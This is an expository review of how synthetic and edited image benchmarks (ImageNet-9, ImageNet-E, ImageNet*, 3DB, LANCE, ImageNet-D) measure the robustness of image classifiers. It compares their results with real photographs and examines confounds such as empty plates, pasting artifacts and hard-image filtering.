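If shape bias made networks robust, a developer could measure it on 1,280 synthetic images instead of collecting real ones. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested this link on 48 networks. All are ResNet-50s trained without outside data, so differences between them can't come from architecture or extra images. Fifteen had adversarial training at various strengths, 12 used some form of augmentation and ten used improved training recipes. The rest include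 three of the networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

Besides shape bias, Gavrikov and Keuper measured how much accuracy remains when a filter leaves only the coarse or only the fine detail of a picture. They also measured the "critical band", the range of detail in which added noise does the most harm. They computed rank correlations between these biases and accuracy on four groups of tests, counting statistically insignificant correlations as zero.

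Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on the first group (ImageNet, a relabelled version of it and ImageNetV2), so networks with a more human-like shape bias tended to do worse on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet-A, only strongly texture-biased networks improved much. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated positively only with accuracy on the "concepts" group (ImageNet-R, sketches and Stylized-ImageNet), and only moderately. That group favours shape bias because Stylized-ImageNet is made in much the same way as the cue-conflict images. Among adversarially trained networks, the relation was an inverted U, with the highest accuracy on concepts at a shape bias of about 0.5.

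The other biases were not much better predictors. Reliance on coarse detail correlated with adversarial robustness and little else. Reliance on fine detail had moderate to strong positive correlations with every measure except adversarial robustness, but the gains levelled off or reversed past a threshold. The centre of the critical band did not correlate with any measure. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single bias explains how well a network generalises, and that earlier studies found clearer links partly because they mixed architectures or looked at only one kind of training or test.

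Shape bias is a poor basis for choosing between models, as a few of their networks show. All columns but the first give accuracy in percent. The stylized test uses only 16 classes, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.21 | 76.2 | 37.1 | 36.2 | 24.1 |
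| Newer torchvision recipe | 0.17 | 80.3 | 38.4 | 41.6 | 28.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8 | 57.5 | 46.8 | 32.6 |
| Strongest adversarial training | 0.72 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 34.8 | 18.6 |
| Stylized pictures only | 0.81 | 60.2 | 90.9 | 40.2 | 30.1 |

The network with the highest shape bias in the table has the second-lowest ImageNet accuracy, and it scores lower on ImageNet-R than the network with the lowest shape bias. But it does much better on renditions and sketches than you would expect from its ImageNet accuracy.

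Taori and colleagues left open whether accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet predicts accuracy under a real change of style. Gavrikov and Keuper's table gives the accuracy of 48 networks on both Stylized-ImageNet and the renditions in ImageNet-R, and the rank correlation between the two is about 0.55. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet predicts accuracy on ImageNet-R about as well, at 0.52. However, accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet is nearly unrelated to accuracy on ordinary ImageNet (−0.20), so the stylized test adds information. Controlling for ordinary ImageNet accuracy raises the rank correlation between Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet-R accuracy to about 0.78.

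That is a much better result than the averaged corruptions achieved on ImageNetV2, and it comes from pairing a synthetic change of style with a real one. However, it was calculated after the fact on one architecture, and many of the 48 networks are close variants of one another, so the true figure could be much lower. Still, a developer who expects a model to encounter drawings and paintings would learn more from its accuracy on stylized pictures than from the shape-bias score those pictures are known for.

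### Swapping the background

A classifier may learn to recognise a cow by the grass around it. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9 to measure this reliance on backgrounds. The dataset groups ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 450 test photographs each. The researchers used the GrabCut algorithm to separate each object from its surroundings, starting from the box that annotators had drawn round it. To make a new background, they took the largest strip outside the box in another photograph and tiled it to fill the frame. They avoided neural networks that fill in missing regions, because such a network might have learned to fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

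They then pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same class (Mixed-Same), from a random class (Mixed-Rand) or from the next class on the list (Mixed-Next). The background gap is

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes a rim of the old background. It can also produce impossible sizes, such as a beetle as large as a car. Classifiers use size as a cue. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds still scored about 23 percent on pictures with the object removed, where guessing gives 11 percent. Xiao and colleagues think it was using the size of the hole.

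Mixed-Same images are cut and pasted in the same way as Mixed-Rand images, so the difference in accuracy between the two sets should exclude most of the artifacts' effect. The results for five networks trained on ImageNet show how much difference this makes. The last two columns split the total loss of accuracy into two parts.

| Network | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Original minus Mixed-Same | Background gap |
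|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3s | 91.0 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 21.3 | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.6 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 15.9 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 95.8 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 14.1 | 8.7 |
| Most accurate of the five | 96.8 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |

ResNet-50's accuracy is about 20 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the original photographs. Only six of those points, the background gap, depend on whether the background matches the class. The other 14 come from the pasting, the tiling and the loss of the object's own surroundings. These artifacts can also change how models rank. The most accurate network loses slightly less accuracy in total than ResNet-50 (19.2 points against 19.9) but has a larger background gap (7.8 against 6.0).

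The control is probably incomplete. A beetle pasted into another beetle photograph is likely to be about the right size, whereas one pasted beside a car is not, so scale may explain some of the background gap. Later tests use other controls. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) puts cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random noise, which keeps the cut edge but removes any scene that could mislead the model. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) puts each of 33 classes on every background in its set, so an experimenter can tell whether a background is difficult in general or only with certain classes.

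Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5 percent of objects they found one that fooled a network. This shows what an attacker could do, but it doesn't predict accuracy in ordinary use, where backgrounds aren't chosen to cause errors. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on all the mixed sets and tended to have smaller background gaps, which is more relevant to a developer. Training on Mixed-Rand pictures almost closed the gap but reduced accuracy on the original photographs.

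### Editing the background with a diffusion model

In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid the cut edges that pasting leaves. They started with 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals in 373 classes and applied 11 edits to each, including changes to the background and to the animal's size, position and direction. Their editing method needs a mask of the animal but no text prompt.

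To change the background, the program adds noise to the photograph and lets a diffusion model remove it over 50 steps. At each step, the program estimates what the finished picture will look like and measures its complexity as the total strength of its spatial frequencies. It then nudges the picture towards more or less complexity, as controlled by a setting called λ (20 gives a busier background, −20 a simpler one). Finally, it uses the mask to put back the original animal with the same amount of noise as its surroundings, so that the remaining steps blend the two.

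Pictures with random new backgrounds were much closer to ImageNet than ImageNet-9 was, with a Fréchet inception distance of 15.57 against 34.99. This distance compares the feature statistics of two sets of images, and lower means closer. To check for less visible traces of editing, Li and colleagues also ran the process with λ at 0, which adds and removes the noise without asking for any change. ResNet-50 lost 2.0 points on those pictures and 13.4 on the busier backgrounds, so the diffusion process alone explains little of the drop. Zero-shot CLIP, which classifies by comparing a picture with class names and has no training on ImageNet labels, lost 4.9 and 15.3 points, so nearly a third of its drop could be an artifact.

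Li and colleagues expected animals to be easier to see against simpler backgrounds, but all 14 ordinary networks in their main comparison lost between 3.8 and 7.8 points on the simplified backgrounds (λ = −20). The simplified scenes may have lost useful context, or the nudging may leave traces that the test at λ = 0 cannot detect. In either case, the 13.4 points that ResNet-50 loses on busy backgrounds are not all due to complexity. The difference between busy and simple backgrounds is only 6.1 points for ResNet-50 and 1.1 for ConvNeXt-B, the steadiest network.

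Relying on shape did not make the ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures more robust to changed backgrounds overall. With random backgrounds it lost 13.6 points, compared with 13.3 for the ordinary network, and it did worse when the animal was very small. A synthetic test of texture would have poorly predicted performance on a synthetic test of background, and there is no reason to expect it to predict performance on real backgrounds any better.

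Li and colleagues also used the test to improve a classifier. They retrained a ResNet-50 while randomly replacing the backgrounds of 8,781 training pictures for which they had masks. Accuracy rose from 77.5 to 79.0 percent on ImageNet, from 65.7 to 67.2 on ImageNetV2 and from 39.6 to 40.7 on ImageNet-R. These are useful gains on real pictures, whereas Taori and colleagues found that training against altered brightness had a negligible effect. But the retraining made the classifier more accurate without making it more robust. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 predicts a rise of about 1.7 points there from the ImageNet gain alone, slightly more than the actual rise of 1.5.

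### Animals in unusual places

Photographs of real animals in unusual places have no cut edges or diffusion traces. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents CounterAnimal, a set of such photographs covering 45 animal classes that match ImageNet labels, along with photographs of the same classes in common places. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the set, gives polar bears on grass as an example of the uncommon group. A model's score is its drop in accuracy from the common group to the uncommon one.

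*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) shows that every CLIP model in the original study loses more than five points. Networks trained on ImageNet are more robust, according to the project's page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* Wang and colleagues add that larger CLIP models and better training data reduce the problem.

These results depend on how the photographs were chosen. The researchers picked groups of photographs on which a CLIP model lost accuracy, which was bound to make CLIP models look fragile and give ImageNet models an advantage. Wang and colleagues object that older tests have the opposite bias, because other researchers typically built them around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) is an example. It sorts photographs by how strongly they show the misleading cues of their class and compares 89 models. CLIP seems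 to have done well in that comparison, but its effective robustness fell significantly after it was fitted with a final layer trained on ImageNet. Two tests made from real photographs can therefore disagree about CLIP because they were built around different weaknesses.

Real photographs also can't hold the animal fixed while the scenery changes. *FOCUS* (2021), another set of familiar objects in common and uncommon settings, measures the gap for an attribute such as weather or location as accuracy on photographs where the attribute is common minus accuracy where it is uncommon. This resembles the background gap of ImageNet-9, but the two groups of photographs in FOCUS show different objects. If animals in unusual places are also further from the camera, the gap includes the effect of distance. *Spuriosity Rankings* found that the gaps for individual classes correlated at 0.69 on average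 between pairs of quite different models, so much of a gap seems to depend on the class and its pictures rather than on the model.

The edited images of ImageNet-E and the photographs of CounterAnimal both show CLIP to be more fragile than supervised networks. With ImageNet-E's random backgrounds, zero-shot CLIP loses 20.1 points and a version fine-tuned on ImageNet loses 18.2, while ViT-B, a supervised network of the same type, loses 11.0. ViT-B's loss is still much smaller after subtracting each model's loss at λ = 0. The agreement between the two tests is informative because nobody selected ImageNet-E's random backgrounds to fool CLIP.

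The fine-tuned version is the more convincing case, because its accuracy on the unedited photographs (93.7 percent) is within the range of the ordinary networks. A line fitted to those 14 networks rises about 2.3 points on random backgrounds for each extra point of original accuracy. It predicts about 81 percent for fine-tuned CLIP after the edit, but the model scores 75.5. Zero-shot CLIP is harder to judge because its original accuracy, 80.0 percent, is far below that of any network used to fit the line. Extending the line that far gives a prediction of about 50 percent, and zero-shot CLIP scores 60. It might therefore count as robust under a test of effective robustness, which compares its score with the line's prediction, even though it counts as fragile when its drop in accuracy is compared with the other networks' drops.

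Adversarially trained networks raise the same difficulty. They have the lowest effective robustness of all the models in *Spuriosity Rankings*. On ImageNet-E, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 also loses more accuracy with random backgrounds than the ordinary one does (15.3 points against 13.3), but it starts about 11 points lower, and its score of 67 percent is well above the roughly 54 percent that the extended line predicts. Checking whether the edited and photographed tests agree on these networks would require running ImageNet-E on ordinary networks with a starting accuracy near 80 percent.

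## Empty plates on grass: checking synthetic failures with photographs

ImageNet-E changes the background around an animal but keeps the original animal. When a generator works from a text prompt, it draws both the object and its surroundings, so the object may change too. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) show that this can badly mislead a developer. They asked Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, for "a photo of a plate in the grass" and gave the pictures to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which classified 2 percent of them correctly.

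The grass had little to do with the failures on synthetic images of plates. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but almost all of those generated by Stable Diffusion were empty. Vendrow and colleagues then used textual inversion to generate plates that looked like those in ImageNet, and the results were very different.

| Generated pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, plates in the grass | 2% |
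| ImageNet-style plates | 90% |
| ImageNet-style plates in the grass | 75% |
| ImageNet-style plates, empty | 6% |

Grass lowered the network's accuracy by 15 points, and the missing food lowered it by 84. The missing food was a confounding shift that accompanied the grass and caused most of the drop.

A baseline of images generated from prompts that didn't mention grass would have exposed the problem, because Stable Diffusion also drew empty plates for those prompts and the network did badly on them. Other classes need such a baseline too. In *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), an older ImageNet network had the right class among its top three answers for 83 percent of real cat and dog pictures but only 15 percent of synthetic ones.

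Collecting real photographs doesn't automatically remove the confounding shift. When Vendrow and colleagues searched Bing for photographs of plates with utensils, almost all the plates were empty too.

### What a few photographs can show

To confirm the explanation, Vendrow and colleagues photographed a real plate with and without food, both on a table and in the grass. Varying food and setting independently separates their effects, which comparing only full plates on tables with empty plates on grass could not do. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) applies the same principle more systematically to synthetic data, though two of its three experiments use simple shapes and procedurally generated scenes.

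The plate photographs appear in a single figure, with the network's answer under each. Vendrow and colleagues report neither how many they took nor an accuracy, so the figure is a demonstration rather than a measurement. It is still useful evidence against an accuracy of 2 percent on plates in the grass, because at that rate the network would have only a one-in-fifty chance of correctly labeling a photograph of a full plate there.

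However, a handful of photographs can't confirm the fall from 90 to 75 percent on grass, so it has still been measured only on synthetic images. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 100 photographs in each setting, showing many different plates.

The 2 percent score was misleading about grass, but it may have correctly indicated a weakness on empty plates. That weakness would matter for a robot that puts away clean dishes, because nearly all the plates it sees would be empty. Its makers would do better to photograph more empty plates than more lawns. The absence of food doesn't fully explain the low score, though, because accuracy also fell sharply on generated plates with blueberries.

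### Textual inversion

Stable Diffusion converts each word of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, before drawing. Textual inversion adds an invented word to the vocabulary and searches for the vector that makes the model draw a particular thing.

For the class "plate", Vendrow and colleagues took ImageNet's training pictures of plates and paired them with prompts such as "a photo of a S", where S is the invented word. The procedure adds noise to a picture and has the diffusion model predict that noise, given the noisy picture and the prompt. It then moves the vector for S slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, the search looks for

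v* = arg min over v of E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, v)‖²

Here x_t is the training picture at noise level t, ε is the noise, and ε_θ is the model's prediction of that noise when the prompt contains the vector v. The objective is the same one used to train the diffusion model, but now the model's weights θ stay fixed and only v changes.

After 3,000 updates, the invented word can go into any prompt, such as "a photo of a S in the grass". Vendrow and colleagues repeated this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and called the result ImageNet*. The invented words help most where the ordinary name is vague. For example, the invented word for arch bridges produced images with columns like those in the ImageNet photographs, while the plain class name did not.

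A single vector has to represent a whole class, though, and the objective doesn't limit it to the object. If most training plates sit on tables, the vector may also encode some of the table and make the generated grass look less like grass. A base accuracy of 90 percent shows that the network recognises the generated plates, but not that they vary as real plates do.

### The CLIP filter

Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to remove pictures that showed the wrong class or lacked the requested shift. They compared each picture with two captions, "a photo of a plate" and "a photo in the grass", and kept only pictures that reached a minimum similarity to both.

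They set the minimum similarity for the object at the 20th percentile of the similarities for the real photographs in ImageNet's validation set, so the threshold would also reject a fifth of those photographs. For the shift, they looked at a few generated pictures around each of several percentiles and chose the lowest percentile at which all of these pictures showed the shift.

The filter kept 80 percent of the pictures for grass, 73 percent for snow and 48 percent for rain, but only 30 percent when the prompt added a person. Crowd workers found the object and the shift more often in the filtered pictures than in the unfiltered ones or in pictures from Bing. Pictures from LAION-5B, a huge web collection, showed the shift about as often as the generated ones but more often lacked the object.

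None of this filtering would have caught the empty plates. An empty plate in the grass matches both captions, and CLIP had no caption about food to compare the image with. Later benchmarks use better filters, but any filter that checks only the class and the requested shift would also miss images like these.

### Lighting and background in ImageNet*

Vendrow and colleagues used ImageNet* to build a benchmark of 23 shifts. The shifts include backgrounds such as beach and forest, weather, lighting, colours, added objects, and styles such as oil painting and embroidery. They tested a range of ready-made classifiers and computed two numbers for each shift. Absolute impact is the average drop in accuracy compared with generated pictures without the shift. The ID/OOD slope is how much accuracy under the shift rises for each extra point of accuracy on the unshifted pictures.

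Pictures set in water and pictures with studio lighting had similar absolute impacts, but water had the steeper slope, so more accurate models recovered more of the lost accuracy there. In general, lighting shifts had lower slopes than background shifts, with colours and similar attributes in between. A team using cameras at dusk would conclude that a model with better ImageNet accuracy won't help much, while a team worried about beach scenes would expect more from the same upgrade.

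Both conclusions are about generated pictures of dusk and beaches. Even the in-distribution accuracy used in the slope was measured on generated pictures. The mix of classes also changes from one shift to another, because Vendrow and colleagues dropped any class with fewer than five pictures left after filtering, and this might explain some of the difference between lighting and background.

The study gives no figure for correlation with a real benchmark, either in the main text or in the appendices, which cover settings, filter statistics and further examples. The obvious next step is to run the same classifiers on labelled photographs taken at dusk and on beaches and see whether the slopes differ in the same direction.

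### Rendering a scene and then rebuilding it

Rendering avoids the empty-plate problem because the object stays the same when the background changes. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a system for such tests. The user supplies 3D models of objects and environments, then lists the properties to vary, such as pose, camera distance, background or texture. The system picks combinations, renders them in the graphics program Blender, runs the classifier on the images and breaks down its accuracy by property.

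Leclerc and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on rendered objects from 16 ImageNet classes. Even with the objects in an easy pose on a white background, accuracy on the renderings differed from accuracy on photographs. The network recognised the lemon in every rendering but in only 76 percent of ImageNet's lemon photographs. It recognised the bowl in only 17.5 percent of renderings but 84 percent of photographs, and the mug in 13.4 percent of renderings but 42 percent of photographs. Because a 3D model represents one particular mug, keeping the object fixed removes a confounding shift but leaves a very small sample.

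Leclerc and colleagues then put the mug into 408 environments. The network did best against skies, fields and mountains and worst indoors and in cities, where one would expect to find a mug. They attribute this to clutter, since accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose. Xiao and colleagues had used ImageNet-9 to measure whether the background suits the class. A kitchen suits a mug but is often cluttered, so a developer could draw opposite conclusions about it from these two tests of "robustness to background".

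For texture, Leclerc and colleagues wrapped eight objects in seven animal skins, such as zebra and crocodile, and rendered all 56 combinations in many poses. Among pictures the network had classified correctly with the original surface, the new texture cut accuracy by 90 to 95 percent, and the network usually classified the object by its skin rather than its shape. Accuracy on these preselected pictures could only fall, but that hardly explains such a large drop. The result supports the cue-conflict experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, and the skin on a rendered teapot follows its curves and catches the light, which a repainted photograph can't do properly.

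Another experiment varied the liquid in the mug, using mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network gave the same answer for every liquid from only 20.7 percent of viewpoints, and it was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. Predictions for plates had the same weakness. ImageNet shows mugs and plates in use, and the networks seem to have learned the contents as part of the object.

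### An agreement of 85 percent

Leclerc and colleagues also ran a physical check, for which they furnished a studio, built a matching 3D model of it, and collected real objects and 3D scans of them. For each object they chose ten renderings, five that the ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had not. They then rebuilt each scene by hand, using a phone app that laid the rendering over the camera's view to line up the object before photographing it.

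On 85 percent of the scenes, the network was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Because half of the chosen renderings were successes and half were failures, the two results would have matched 50 percent of the time if they were unrelated. The observed agreement is therefore 70 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

That is good evidence that failures in these renderings are mostly real failures, at least for a ResNet-18 in one room. It doesn't show that the renderer predicts accuracy levels well, because the researchers chose the even split of successes and failures. They also don't describe how they picked the five of each. If they favoured clear cases, agreement on borderline scenes would be lower.

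Agreement was higher for objects with simple, non-metallic surfaces, such as the bowl, mug and sandal, than for the hammer and drill. The scanning method could not capture how metal reflects light, so the researchers had to adjust the surfaces by hand. The difference is plausible, but ten scenes per object is a small sample. Nine agreements out of ten, for instance, are compatible with a true rate from about 56 to nearly 100 percent. Leclerc and colleagues say it would take a larger study to show whether better surfaces raise agreement.

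The photographs varied only the object's pose, location and orientation, so the 85 percent figure doesn't cover the background and texture results, which are the ones that concern attribute shifts. The trouble with metal is a reason not to extend the figure to those results, since a change of material depends on the part of the rendering that seemed least reliable.

### Flies on flowers

A developer can use an image generator to search for failures nobody has thought of, and then look for photographs of them. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) automated the search in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*. Their system generates pictures of a class with Imagen, a text-to-image model, and collects those that a classifier mislabels. A captioning model describes them, and Imagen generates new pictures from the descriptions. If the classifier's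 error rate on pictures from a description is well above its rate on pictures from the plain prompt, the description becomes a hypothesis about what causes the errors.

A ResNet-50 misclassified generated flies as bees in 0.0014 percent of pictures. When the prompt specified a fly on a flower, the rate was 0.72 percent, about 500 times as high. The model misclassified crayfish as "chainlink fence" in 0.00047 percent of pictures, and in 1.73 percent when they were in a net.

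These rates are small enough for the generator's own mistakes to matter. Wiles and colleagues estimate that it draws the wrong object 1.45 percent of the time even for unambiguous prompts, which is twice the rate at which the classifier labelled flies on flowers as bees. Some of the supposed flies may therefore have been bees. The generator also made about 9 percent of its crayfish blue, a colour that occurs in about one real crayfish in 10,000.

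To check the two failures, Wiles and colleagues found 30 photographs for each of four searches on Google Images.

| Search | Wrong answer counted | Errors in 30 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | Bee | 0 |
| Fly on flower | Bee | 2 |
| Crayfish | Chainlink fence | 0 |
| Crayfish in net | Chainlink fence | 4 |

Both changes go in the predicted direction, but neither is statistically significant by itself. If flowers made no difference, both bee errors would still fall among the flower photographs about a quarter of the time. For the crayfish, the corresponding chance is about 6 percent. The searches may also have changed more than the setting. Many of the flies that visit flowers are hoverflies, which often look like bees, so a search for flies on flowers may well return different insects than a search for flies alone.

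On plain prompts, the ResNet-50 failed on 0.48 percent of generated flies but 8 percent of the fly photographs in ImageNet's test set. Wiles and colleagues suggest that this is because Imagen draws unusually typical examples. Imagen's pictures were too easy and Stable Diffusion's plates were too hard, so developers have no standard correction for a generated score.

### Thirty failures that did not show up

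Wiles and colleagues report a larger check in an appendix to the same study. For 36 further pairs of true and wrong labels, they downloaded the first 100 Google results for each prompt and ran five ResNet-50s on them. The predicted confusion appeared in only six of the 36 pairs, and in all six it was more frequent with the longer prompt. The table shows four of the six, with the rate for the plain prompt followed by the rate for the longer one.

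| Confusion | Added description | Generated pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin as hummingbird | Flying | 0.0032% → 7.35% | 1.10% → 10.31% |
| Chameleon as agama | Orange and white, holding a stick | 0.15% → 1.01% | 1.70% → 4.35% |
| Lighthouse as submarine | On a small island at the horizon | 0.041% → 12.5% | 0.38% → 2.68% |
| Lighter as candle | With a flame | 5.37% → 41.67% | 0.65% → 2.63% |

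The generated pictures predicted which description would cause more errors but not how many more. A flame raised the error rate by 36 percentage points on generated pictures of lighters and by 2 points on photographs. For robins in flight, the increase was slightly larger on the photographs.

In the other 30 pairs, the confusion never occurred on the photographs with either prompt. Wiles and colleagues think there were probably too few photographs to reveal it. This is plausible for a failure with a true rate of 1 percent, which 100 matching photographs would miss about 37 percent of the time. But eight of the 30 had rates above 5 percent on generated pictures, and 100 photographs would miss a failure with a true rate of 5 percent only 0.6 percent of the time. The ResNet-50 mistook 75 percent of generated white envelopes with a red dot for ping-pong balls, but none of the five networks made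 that mistake on any photograph.

Perhaps Google returned hardly any envelopes with red dots. Wiles and colleagues warn that search results stop matching the prompt further down the list, and they note that the generator can produce scenes that no search engine will find. Or the mistake may depend on how Imagen draws envelopes. A developer could find out by drawing red dots on a few real envelopes and photographing them.

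### Controls without photographs

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) reduced the generator's freedom by editing existing photographs. A captioning model describes an ImageNet picture, and a language model changes one element of the caption, such as the background, an adjective or the medium. Stable Diffusion then redraws the picture to fit the new caption while keeping as much of the rest as possible. The paper applied this method to 15 classes for which networks are known to tend to rely on context.

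In the main control, the photographs went through the same process with their captions unchanged. Accuracy on these reconstructions was within 0.4 points of the original for all four models, so the redrawing itself does almost no harm. The models lost between 4.2 and 8.0 points on the edited pictures.

A reconstruction control can reveal the generator's fine-grained traces but not unrequested changes in content. Both can matter, at least in training. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024), networks trained on real pictures with generator artifacts added did better than networks trained on fully synthetic pictures, so artifacts alone did not explain why the synthetic pictures were worse. Prabhu and colleagues give examples of unrequested changes in their own set. When they changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator also altered the person's apparent gender and build.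 When they changed a typewriter to a stapler, the labelled object, a space bar, disappeared.

Fifteen people judged a sample of 50 edited pictures and found that the label was still plausible for 95 percent of them. The other 5 percent matters because the accuracy drops are also small. If 5 percent of all the edited pictures no longer show the labelled object and a network gets all of those wrong, ConvNeXt, which started at 85.4 percent, would lose 4.3 points from this alone, slightly more than its measured drop of 4.2. Bad labels would also account for 4.0 points of ResNet-50's 5.8-point drop and 2.8 points of CLIP's 8.0-point drop. The 95 percent is a rough estimate, so the real effect of bad labels could be much smaller or larger.

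Prabhu and colleagues did not test the edits on matched photographs. Some of these tests would be easy. Confidence in "seat belt" fell when the buckle changed from silver to gold, and a researcher could check this by photographing a real buckle before and after painting it gold. Photographing schnauzers pulling a sled, another edit that fooled ResNet-50, would be much harder.

LANCE makes its edits without using the classifier. *DiG-IN* (2024) instead adjusts the inputs of a diffusion model until the images produce a chosen effect, such as the largest possible disagreement between two classifiers, and it used this method to find systematic failures of zero-shot CLIP. This kind of search can exploit a flaw in the generator as easily as a weakness in the classifier, so the failures it finds need to be checked against photographs more than those found with randomly chosen edits.

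## ImageNet-D: generated backgrounds, textures and materials, filtered for difficulty

A generator can produce far more pictures than a test needs, so benchmark makers have to choose which to keep. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) kept only pictures that four existing models all got wrong. This filtering, known as hard-image mining, makes a test more difficult and changes what a score on it means.

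### Building the set

Zhang and colleagues started with the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, a set of photos of objects in varied scenes. They took 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials from Broden, a dataset of labelled visual concepts, and paired every class with every attribute to get 61,811 combinations. They then used Stable Diffusion to generate images from short prompts, such as a backpack in a wheat field, a knitted backpack or a backpack made of leather. Each prompt named one attribute and one class, and the class became the image's label. The prompts didn't keep the object itself the same, so the problem of the empty plates could occur here too.

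The four filtering models, or surrogates, were three versions of CLIP (ViT-L/14, the same network at a higher resolution, and a smaller one based on a ResNet-50) and an ordinary ResNet-50. A picture stayed in the set only if all four misclassified it. In one picture that stayed, CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled a plunger on a badminton court "tennis racket". The same model mistook a bench in a swimming pool for swimming trunks.

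Graduate students then checked the pictures, and crowd workers checked them after that. Ten workers judged whether they could recognise the intended object in each picture and whether the object shown could be used as that object. Zhang and colleagues included repeated pictures and pictures with obvious answers to catch careless workers, and discarded those workers' responses. The 679 workers who passed these checks reached 91 percent agreement.

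A yes to either question was enough, and the second is a loose criterion. An upturned crate can be used as a chair, and if a picture of one is labeled "chair", the test counts "crate" as an error.

The finished set has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material, so a model's overall score depends mostly on its accuracy on the background images.

### Accuracy before and after filtering

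In the unfiltered pool, CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified 95.8 percent of the background pictures, 94.0 percent of the texture pictures and 93.8 percent of the material pictures. Its accuracy was 74.6 percent on ImageNet and 66.9 percent on ObjectNet. Its accuracy on the finished set is necessarily zero because it was one of the surrogates.

For 20 classifiers that were not surrogates, accuracy on ImageNet-D ranged from 7 to 22 percent. Each scored 14 to 33 percentage points higher on ObjectNet. A developer estimating accuracy on real photographs would have guessed far too high from the unfiltered pool and far too low from ImageNet-D.

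The high accuracy on the pool is a little surprising, since Dünkel and colleagues say that Stable Diffusion's pictures significantly lower classifiers' accuracy. Perhaps CLIP has an advantage because, like Stable Diffusion, it learned from captioned pictures on the web. Zhang and colleagues give no pool accuracy for networks trained on ImageNet, so it is hard to tell whether the pool was easy for classifiers in general or only for CLIP.

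The ImageNet-D paper also tested filtering with one to eight surrogate models. As the number of surrogates increased, accuracy fell for three models not used in the filtering, though more slowly after the fourth surrogate. Accuracy on the finished set therefore depends partly on the number of surrogates.

The clearest evidence of what filtering does comes from a control in which Zhang and colleagues applied the same rule to ordinary ImageNet photographs. They then used the remaining photographs to test three models that had not been used in the filtering.

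| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet, filtered | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 21.90% |
| LLaVA | 79.32% | 41.43% | 49.65% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 65.22% | 71.96% |

LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 are language models that can answer questions about pictures. They chose between the correct class and the wrong class to which CLIP ViT-L/14 gave the highest probability, so random guessing would be correct about 50 percent of the time.

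Zhang and colleagues conclude that failures on generated pictures carry over to new models about as well as failures on real ones, and the table supports this. It also shows that filtering alone, with no change of background, texture or material, lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by 57 points, more than the 46 points it lost between ImageNet and ImageNet-D. The paper's headline drops of up to 60 points are therefore very weak evidence of how much harm a new background does. Measuring that would require generated pictures without the attribute, filtered in the same way.

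For a model f and surrogates g₁ to g₄, accuracy on the filtered set is

A(f) = P(f is right | g₁, g₂, g₃ and g₄ are all wrong)

The accuracy of f on the filtered set depends on how many mistakes f makes and how far they overlap with those of the surrogates. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that the surrogates all fail on the same 4 percent of a pool, and those images become the filtered set. Model A fails on 6 percent of the whole pool, including four fifths of the filtered images, so it scores 20 percent on the filtered set. Model B fails on more of the pool, 8 percent, but on only three fifths of the filtered images, so it scores 40 percent, twice as high as model A.

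### Wrong labels among the hard pictures

This kind of filter treats a mislabelled picture as a hard one, because a good classifier gets it "wrong" every time. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which people have relabelled twice. The ImageNet-D rule kept 10.8 percent of the photographs. Of those, 41.4 percent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 percent of the full set. So the rule kept about 40 percent of the mislabelled photographs but only about 7 percent of the correctly labelled ones.

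Label errors probably explain part of the low scores on filtered ImageNet in the table above. If roughly two in five of those labels were wrong, CLIP ViT-B/16 would have scored about 19 percent on the correctly labeled images, close to its 22 percent on ImageNet-D. This estimate is rough because Guo filtered all 1,000 classes and Zhang and colleagues may have used fewer.

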